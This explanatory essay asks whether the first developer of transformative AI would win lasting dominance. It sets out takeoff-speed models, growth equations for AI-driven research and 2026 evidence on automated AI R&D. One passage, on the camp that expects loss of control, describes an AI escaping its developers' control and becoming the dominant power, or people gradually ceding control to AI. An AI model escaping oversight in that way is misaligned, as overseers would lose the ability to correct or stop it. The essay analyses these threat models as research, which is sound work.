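# Would the first developer of transformative AI win everything, and would that make other issues secondary?

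## What the claim says and where it came from

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some people who expect it argue that whoever builds it first, whether a company, a government or an alliance, will gain lasting dominance over everyone else. Some of them therefore conclude that tax policy, trade, housing and most other issues governments argue about matter little compared with who builds transformative AI first.

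"Transformative" describes an AI system's effect on the world, while two related terms describe its abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do nearly all human cognitive work about as well as people can, but it would not be transformative if nobody deployed it. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

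### Five premises

The whole claim needs all of the following.

1. **Takeoff is fast.** Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The usual reason to expect a short one is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapidly accelerating progress that comes from AI doing the research that improves AI. The shorter the generation time (how long one AI system takes to help produce a better one), the faster this loop can turn.
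2. **The first developer gets far ahead.**
3. **The gap turns into dominance**, by military or economic means.
4. **The dominance lasts.** The result is lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse.
5. **Other issues are therefore secondary.**

The first premise supports the second because faster progress can widen the capability gap between two developers even if the lead stays the same. The lead is how many months the follower needs to reach what the leader can do today, and the capability gap is how much more the leader's AI can do at the same moment. Suppose a follower trails by six months. If the leader's progress then becomes ten times faster, and the follower's does the same six months later, the lead is still six months, but for a while the gap amounts to five years of progress at the old pace. This is the reasoning behind a much-quoted line by Leopold Aschenbrenner,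 a former OpenAI employee, that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a stronger version of the claim from the writings of people who hold it. In this version, once AI systems do most AI research, only the quality of a developer's best system limits its pace, so any gap between developers grows faster and faster. That conclusion follows only if the developers who are behind cannot catch up by copying. Diffusion, the spread of a technology to rivals and users by imitation, trade, theft or independent discovery, tends to narrow the gap.

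The second premise does not strictly need the first, though. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that dominance was possible without a fast takeoff. By a soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A few months later he decided that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he advised against including the original in a collection of the year's best posts and offered a repaired version. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, have also modelled an economic route that does not need the first premise. They call an early lead a decisive economic advantage if it reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

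Premise 4 needs premise 3, because dominance must exist before it can last, but it doesn't follow from premise 3. Amadori and colleagues describe a winner that uses its advantage, by threat or force, to shut down every other AI programme. Permanence therefore depends partly on what the winner is willing to do, and on whether it stays stable at home, which Amadori and colleagues also leave open.

The fifth premise is a judgement about what deserves attention, while the other four are predictions. Someone could accept lasting dominance and still think that the winner's laws, institutions and economy matter enormously, because they will shape what it does with its power. Many people who expect AI to kill everyone put it above every other issue, and one could do so while rejecting dominance altogether.

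Judging the premises separately is useful because the conclusion can be unlikely even when each premise is likely. If each of the first four had an illustrative 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of lasting dominance by this route would be about 24%. Routes that skip a premise, like RAND's, would add to that figure.

### Fast, discontinuous, local

People who argue about takeoff often misunderstand each other because they use "fast" for three separate properties. A fast takeoff is short in calendar time. In a discontinuous takeoff, AI jumps well above the trend of earlier progress. In a local takeoff, one project pulls away from the rest of the world.

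Each of these properties can occur without the others. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, but he expects progress to be spread across many projects, with none far ahead, which would be fast but not local. A jump could reach everyone at once if the idea behind it were published in a paper. A single company could also pull ahead of its rivals over fifteen years without any jump. Premise 2 is a claim about locality, but speed and jumps matter to it because they make a given lead worth more.

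The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoff speed by duration. In AI Impacts' summary of his categories, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on world output instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling.

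Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic acceleration in history. World output would double in four years, which means growth of about 19% a year. It has lately grown at something like 3%, a rate that takes over 23 years to double it. A slow takeoff differs from a fast one mainly in that people would see it coming. Christiano has said that the real disagreement is about the world just before powerful AGI arrives. He expects weaker systems to have already transformed the world by then. On the other view, the world still looks ordinary, except that somebody is about to gain overwhelming power. That view fits the winner-takes-all claim much better, because it leaves everyone else unprepared.

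As *a slow takeoff might still look fast* points out, the test has a weakness because AI could improve gradually and barely show up in total output until very late. Suppose the AI-driven part of the economy starts at 1% of output and quadruples every year while the rest stays constant. Total output grows by only 63% over the first three years, then more than doubles in the fourth. This would count as fast under Christiano's test, even though the AI sector grew at a steady rate throughout.

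Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, avoids this by measuring what AI could do rather than what the economy has done with it. He defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This period ends roughly where Bostrom's takeoff begins. None of these definitions takes into account who owns the systems, so a takeoff could meet Christiano's test for slowness and still leave one actor dominant, as Kokotajlo argued.

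### What counts as winning

"Winning" is at least as ambiguous. A first-mover advantage is any benefit from being first, and it may be small or temporary. The United States had one in nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Market leadership means having the largest share of a market, and it doesn't require being first. Google came to lead web search after other search engines were already in use.

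Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is far more demanding. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he defined it as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for the project or state holding it to achieve "complete world domination" if it chose. No country has ever had such a lead. A state would have one if, for example, it could destroy every rival's nuclear forces at once without serious losses of its own.

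A singleton is a kind of world order, whereas a decisive strategic advantage is a capability that its holder may or may not use. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) describes a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world government would be a singleton whether it was democratic or totalitarian. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, adds that a singleton need not be a government, as long as humanity behaves roughly like one coherent agent. States could in principle form a singleton by treaty, without conquest.

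Much of the confusion in this debate comes from inferring total domination from evidence of a large advantage. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. He adds North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently repelled attempts at contact. The island is a weaker example, as he partly admits, because outsiders have little to gain there and so hardly try. But he is right that the outcome depends on how much the stronger side is willing to sacrifice. A power that could destroy an opponent may still be unable to make that opponent do what it wants without sacrificing more than it will accept. Anyone who claims the first developer would have a decisive strategic advantage should say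 whether they mean the ability to destroy opponents or the ability to control them at an acceptable sacrifice.

### From Good to Trump

The oldest part of the argument dates to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good described a machine that could design better machines. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026) recounts his idea that such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion and be the last invention humanity ever needed to make. This is roughly premise 1, and it is about humanity as a whole, not about which rival would win.

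Bostrom supplied the rest of the vocabulary. He first wrote a note on singletons, and later, in *Superintelligence*, he connected the speed of takeoff to whether one project could end up in charge. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had already argued about this at length in 2008. Christiano took up the gradualist side in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*.

For most of this time the argument stayed among specialists. Politicians and executives talked about an "AI race" with China, but Mateusz notes that until recently it was unclear whether they meant anything beyond ordinary economic competition. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned the US Senate that regulation might let China make faster progress, a warning that could have applied to almost any industry. Mateusz dates the change to 2024 and credits mainly two essays. Aschenbrenner's *Situational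 Awareness* called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that superintelligence would bring a military advantage decisive even against nuclear deterrents. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was gentler in tone and described a coalition of democracies turning superiority in AI into a "durable advantage". The same year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

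Trump gave his version on 13 September 2026, at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. According to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he replied that the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He didn't say what the winner wins, so the line could mean market leadership or world domination, and he made none of Bostrom's distinctions. But he offered it as a reason not to dwell on guardrails, which implied a mild form of premise 5.

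### Who believes what

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines: dominance, extinction and replacement. The dominance doctrine is the view set out above. It assumes, though its supporters don't always say so, that the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it. Its supporters are also less sure of the outcome than you would think from the slogans. They treat China as a serious contender, and they say the democracies must try to stay ahead but don't promise that this will work.

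Those who expect loss of control mostly agree with the dominance camp about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they reject the assumption that its developer could control it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the first developer wins nothing. Rendall and colleagues write, in the terms of international relations, that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy between states with hierarchy, but an AI that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". Yudkowsky, the best-known member of this camp, expects humanity's end to come suddenly. Others in it expect people to hand over control gradually, as AI systems replace them in one role after another.

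The third camp expects gradual diffusion. In his essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo, who disagrees with this camp, fairly paraphrases its view that growth will be continuous, that many projects will share in it through trade and theft, and that coalitions will form against any front-runner. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre for a related doubt, that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production and be put into practice before they change anything.

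This view is close to what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, the belief that AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the economic or geopolitical order. But diffusion is a claim about who gets the technology, and it is compatible with enormous change. Hanson describes an economy that doubles in months and that no single actor controls, so he fits easily in the diffusion camp but hardly at all in the replacement doctrine.

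Many people also hedge. Christiano, the leading gradualist, still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Amodei, who wrote some of the most quoted lines supporting the dominance view, called on the industry the day before Trump spoke at Doonbeg to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

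## How AI research done by AI could speed up progress

The usual case for a fast takeoff rests on a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI. A weak form of this loop already exists, since developers use AI to write training code and look for faster algorithms. It is less obvious that the loop would make progress speed up, because each improvement adds to the AI labour available for research but also uses up one of the easier discoveries, leaving the harder ones.

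Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes two possible outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle", terms it takes from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In a foom, a given percentage improvement in AI software leads to a larger percentage improvement in the research that follows, so progress accelerates. In a fizzle, it leads to a smaller one, so progress slows. A fizzle could still go on for decades, with each doubling taking longer than the last.

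The loop can also run through different kinds of work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) estimates that one round takes decades if the improvement is a new way of making chips, months if it is a better pretraining method, and seconds if it is a better scaffold. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and a scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. Most recent research on the loop focuses on software, which developers can improve without building new factories. A software intelligence explosion is one that happens on a fixed stock of chips.

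### The growth equation

The standard model ties the speed of progress to the level AI has already reached:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI's capability, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r determines how strongly current capability affects further progress.

If r equals 1, A doubles at regular intervals, which is exponential growth. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, though A can still grow without limit. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last by a constant factor, so the doubling times add up to a finite total, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on adds up to 2. A therefore passes every level before a fixed date. On a graph, its curve climbs towards a vertical line at that date (a vertical asymptote), and mathematicians call this point a singularity. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes a real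 AI system would reach that point. People who use the model expect it to fit for a while and then fail, as an exponential model does when growth turns out to follow an S-curve.

The value of r depends on how research works. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some do the same work or get in each other's way. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing by the same percentage every year. If it is higher, their percentage gains shrink as technology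 advances.

Jones was thinking of human researchers, and better technology does not immediately produce more of those. AI researchers are different. Suppose A measures efficiency, meaning how much research work AI does with each unit of computing power, and C is the computing power that a developer gives to research. AI labour is then L = CA, and putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

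With C fixed, this is the standard model with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 exactly when λ > β. Progress accelerates if the extra AI labour, after allowing for duplicated effort, outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

Strictly speaking, this describes an explosion of labour, because a rise in A means more AI researchers, not cleverer ones. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

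Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling of A then multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(0.6−0.4), which is about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months if one doesn't round the 0.87, and that is where the vertical asymptote stands. If the two values change places, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last and there is no asymptote. Ten doublings make roughly a thousandfold increase, and over several of those the two cases end up absurdly far apart:

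| Time needed for | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first thousandfold increase | 35 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| the second | 9 months | 5 years | 40 years |
| the third | 2 months | 5 years | 161 years |

Nobody knows λ or β nearly well enough to say which column AI research belongs in.

The letter r is confusing because Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 paper on the software intelligence explosion, use it for something else. Their r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives the example that if doubling the number of researchers quadruples software efficiency, the returns are 2. In Jones's equation this quantity is λ/β, so "returns ratio" is a safer name. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence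 explosion be?*, build on that paper and write the ratio as λα/β. The extra term α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of thinking in AI research, as opposed to computing power for experiments. Adding α to Ord's version changes his exponent to 1 + λα − β.

The exponent and the returns ratio both pass 1 when λα equals β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but they measure the amount of acceleration differently. The exponent minus 1 equals β × (returns ratio − 1), so when β is small the exponent stays close to 1 even if the returns ratio is well above 1. In the worked example the exponent is 1.2 and the returns ratio is 1.5. Davidson and Houlden's median values (λ = 0.6, α = 0.5, β = 0.25) give an exponent of 1.05 and a returns ratio of 1.2. Anyone who mistook that 1.2 for Ord's exponent would expect each doubling to take 13% less time than the last, when the model implies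 about 3%.

### Improvement comes in rounds

In the growth equation, every improvement speeds up research immediately, but real developers have to design, train and deploy a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord's main result is that whether growth has a vertical asymptote depends almost entirely on how long this takes, which is called the generation time.

His reasoning is simple. Each round of the loop adds some finite amount to A, so any finite number of rounds leaves A finite, however large the improvements are. To reach an asymptote, AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before a fixed date. If T_n is the length of the nth round and ΔA_n is the improvement it brings, Ord's theorem says that A has an asymptote if and only if

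- the sum of all the T_n is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite.

The condition on improvements is easy to meet. Adding the same amount every round is enough, and so is adding 1, then ½, then ⅓ and so on, because the total still grows without limit. The condition on time is much harder to meet, and bigger improvements can't compensate for rounds that shrink too slowly. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on would together take forever, even though their lengths shrink towards zero, while rounds of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on would take two years in total.

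In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that would pass both tests. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. If AI took over the work of making them faster, then after one doubling the AI researchers would think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in half a year, and so on, completing infinitely many doublings by the end of the fourth year. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speed need not double each time. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the total time for infinitely many generations is still finite, but if it is only n times as fast, the total is infinite. Ord finds the example instructive but impractical, because faster chips have needed ever more researchers and money, and a new generation takes time to manufacture however quickly its designers think.

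Generation time differs from doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. If the AI in the worked example improves only once every six months, adding A^1.2 each time from a starting level of 1, then after eight rounds (48 months) A is about 5,200 times its starting level. The eighth round alone multiplies it by five. The doubling time falls towards zero, but A never reaches infinity because each round has a fixed length. In the smooth equation, A reaches infinity almost two months before the eighth round ends.

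This makes growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote the normal case. It happens whenever improvements grow fast enough but rounds can't keep getting shorter. In the smooth models, it was a curiosity. The equation dA/dt = A log(A) produces it, but equations with the usual power of A can't. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the logarithmic version because he found infinite knowledge in a finite world hard to explain. Accelerating growth is therefore not enough to show that an asymptote is coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would never reach an asymptote. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times.

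Takeoff could still be fast without an asymptote. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord thinks a more dramatic path is plausible, in which progress accelerates as automation cuts generation times from human speeds to machine speeds, then settles into a much steeper exponential once those times can fall no further. Progress would eventually level off, but AI could advance very far before then.

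### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden try to put numbers on this. They start when a developer has AI that can fully automate its own research, which they define as the ability to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on the developer's computing power stays constant, so all progress comes from software, and nobody pauses for safety or legal checks. They run the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

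| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns ratio, λα/β | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gain from parallel labour, λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Room left before software reaches its limits, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. For the same amounts of progress in under four months, their estimates are about 40% and 10%. They measure progress in years at the recent pace from chips and software together. They attribute half of that pace to software, so three years of progress means six years' worth of software improvement. At recent rates, three years of progress is also about a thousandfold rise in effective compute, which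 is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

The initial speed-up is far smaller than the increase in labour, which is 900-fold (30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast). Extra copies duplicate each other's work, and the computing power available for experiments limits the gains from both extra copies and faster thinking. With the median values, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8 times and thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5 times, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a speed-up of 8 times to be cautious, after also considering AI researchers' own guesses.

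The initial speed-up matters more to the headline result than the feedback loop does. An eightfold speed-up in software alone, with no further acceleration, would bring eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of overall progress. The loop adds little at the median values. The first doubling takes about eleven days, and the second is only about 3% shorter. The returns ratio then falls as software nears its limits, and it drops below 1 after about seven doublings, so progress speeds up for less than three months before it begins to slow. Getting ten years of progress in one year requires both a distant limit on software and returns that stay high until software is close to that limit.

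Much also depends on the returns ratio, and the evidence for it is thin. Davidson and Houlden start with an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after pretraining. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time. Each adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement to this kind of weakness in the data and in the Jones model itself.

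The limits of software are even more speculative. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first AI able to automate research would take 100 to a million times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They argue that the brain is also far from optimal, because people live too briefly to learn from much data and spend little of that time on relevant material. In total, they allow for efficiency improvements of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For comparison, they cite an estimate that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 improved by two orders of magnitude in three years.

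Some of Davidson and Houlden's simplifications make the explosion look smaller than it might be, because computing power would probably keep growing and AI might find a wholly new approach. Others make it look bigger, because weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easy discoveries before full automation. They also tested a version in which developers must shorten their training runs as progress accelerates, and the results changed by only a couple of percentage points. That version still lets training runs keep getting shorter, which Ord doubts can continue for long. However, a minimum training time is a much smaller obstacle to three years of progress than to an infinite amount.

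Davidson and Houlden take a middle position on how fast AI could improve. Bostrom thought AI could plausibly go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. Davidson and Houlden don't expect even 30 years of progress in one year without a major change in how AI works. They give a roughly 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others.

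### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the idea rests on growth assumptions that nobody has justified. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that self-improving AI would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, which would require sustained rapid growth. He recalls a well-known model from 1960 in which the world's population, then growing at an accelerating rate, became infinite by 2026.

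One of Thorstad's objections is that **good ideas get harder to find**. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad adds that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

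He is right about that, but the growth equation already includes it, as β. In the worked example, ten doublings of A make a further improvement of the same percentage 16 times harder, but the larger AI workforce gets 64 times as much done, even after duplicated effort, so progress is four times faster. Thorstad's semiconductor figures look rather favourable to an explosion. An eighteenfold rise in effort is about four doublings, and over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, which gives a returns ratio of around five. Chips couldn't do their own research, though, and the effort included factories and equipment as well as labour. Still, diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough, and in drug discovery they may well be.

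His point about bottlenecks is stronger. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Davidson and Houlden's model has no such ceiling, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of computing power. Whether that holds in practice is one of the most important open questions about the loop, and the evidence is mixed.

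Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated this kind of bottleneck with agents that make progress by testing hypotheses, where a test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, like physical experiments, and 9.4 when they were fast and digital. Software research is mostly digital, but a large training run takes months, so it probably falls between the two. A bottleneck that limited the speed-up to ten times would rule out Solomonoff's four-year singularity but still allow a decade of progress in a year.

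Thorstad's argument from **physical limits** is mainly about hardware. Transistors are now only about ten times the diameter of an atom, circuits overheat, and new factories cost billions. These limits matter a great deal for a feedback loop that depends on new chips, but less for a software explosion, which by definition uses existing ones. Software must have limits too, and everyone who models the loop expects growth to level off eventually. They disagree about how far above human ability that would happen, and neither Thorstad's examples nor Davidson and Houlden's guesses settle the question.

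He also argues that **intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it**. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

Much of this depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings, as Ord points out, are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Taking logarithms can turn exponential growth into a straight line, but growth that reaches infinity in a finite time still does so on a logarithmic scale. The simplest growth equation doesn't need an intelligence scale, because doubling A means the same chips can run twice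 as many AI researchers. Thorstad's objection still counts against anyone who infers a millionfold rise in intelligence from a millionfold rise in computing power, and then infers godlike abilities from that.

Finally, Thorstad holds that **extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence**, and that the best-known defenders of the hypothesis haven't supplied it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he noted that Alan Turing wasn't very different from an average person, yet he helped invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing of the kind. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Ord's mathematics supports him, since returns over any limited period can't show whether growth will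 continue to an asymptote.

Bostrom's argument has a similar gap. He modeled the rate of AI improvement as the effort put into it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each unit of improvement takes. According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom used past trends in hardware and software to suggest that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to a system's power. If the system also does the research, the growth equation has an exponent of 2. Within Jones's limits on the parameters, this requires that no effort is ever duplicated and that ideas never get harder to find. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

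Thorstad's demand for better evidence is entirely fair against that model. It has less force against Davidson and Houlden, who claim only that three years of progress would probably happen in one. Their claim requires neither an asymptote nor an exponent far above 1.

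## What the evidence says about takeoff speed

AI has improved quickly for years, but largely because developers kept adding compute and staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If AI were already speeding up its own development through a strong feedback loop, progress would be faster than those inputs can explain.

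How fast takeoff looks depends on whether one measures AI's abilities, the research that improves them, or the use of AI in the economy. Each can speed up without the others, and in 2026 they moved at very different rates.

### Capability

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks an AI can do. For a set of mostly software tasks, it estimates how long each takes skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon first doubled about every seven months and, since 2024, has doubled about every three. The horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year at the earlier rate and sixteenfold at the later one.

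METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest model it tested in spring 2026 had already reached that level. METR's chart therefore can't show whether growth has since sped up, slowed or stayed the same.

The test tasks are also tidier than real work, because a machine has to be able to judge whether the AI succeeded. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks this makes extrapolations from METR's chart badly misleading. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on the research tasks its AI does inside the company. The length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The data cover only four months, and Naam has hardly any on Anthropic, which has released less than OpenAI. But the feedback loop depends on real research tasks, so his evidence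 deserves more weight than another benchmark would.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. A point has no natural meaning, but for scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points.

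On that estimate, effective compute would have to grow about ninefold a year to produce a gain of 14 or 15 points a year. Growth in training compute (four- to fivefold) and algorithmic efficiency (about threefold) would together bring 12- to 15-fold growth, which is more than enough. The index therefore gives no sign that progress has accelerated since 2024, even though AI has done more and more of the research. AI could still have contributed to the trend if its help made up for ideas getting harder to find.

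### AI research

Companies have automated their research much faster than these capability trends would suggest. Until 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people used chatbots to write short pieces of code and copied the output into their text editors. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files. The main measurements of what has changed since come from Anthropic and METR:

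| Measure | Change | Who measured it and how |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | from low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic, from its own code |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | from 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8 times as many, 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic, from its own code |
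| Productivity of Anthropic's technical staff | about 4 times as high with AI | Anthropic, by asking them |
| Productivity of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times as high with AI | METR, by asking them |
| Pace of AI progress at Anthropic | about 2 times its historical rate | METR, from test scores |

The gains from AI shrink as the measure gets closer to actual progress. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, but progress only roughly doubled. More code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries, and researchers still have to wait for their experiments to finish. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues mention an influential 2025 experiment in which AI reduced programmers' productivity.

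The 26% figure counts work that Claude does with only high-level human supervision. Even if Claude did that work instantly, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast unless the rest sped up too. The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is more impressive than the level itself, although Anthropic was in effect using Claude to grade itself.

Anthropic was more cautious about the overall pace, saying in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the report it publishes alongside a new model) that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR published its own estimate on 5 November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR wouldn't be surprised by any value between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, and it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.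 The two findings are compatible, since METR's range includes values below 2 and a recent speed-up need not be sustained.

METR's estimate is the best available, but outsiders can't check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. METR also depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

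OpenAI has published more about the resources it devotes to automation than about the results. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A later OpenAI chart, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, shows the median researcher's daily AI spending rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Most of the rise came in the last few weeks, and Willison's best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI presumably wouldn't spend this much if the agents were useless, but the figures don't show how much the agents speed up its research.

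AI looks less capable in tests of what it can do alone. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to the news site The Decoder, contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each, but they made only small contributions.

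One explanation is that AI has so far found the easiest improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps someone pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, the harvest goes very quickly at first, then slows to the speed of the person picking the remaining apples from a ladder. A taller robot would then speed up the harvest, but more robots of the same height wouldn't.

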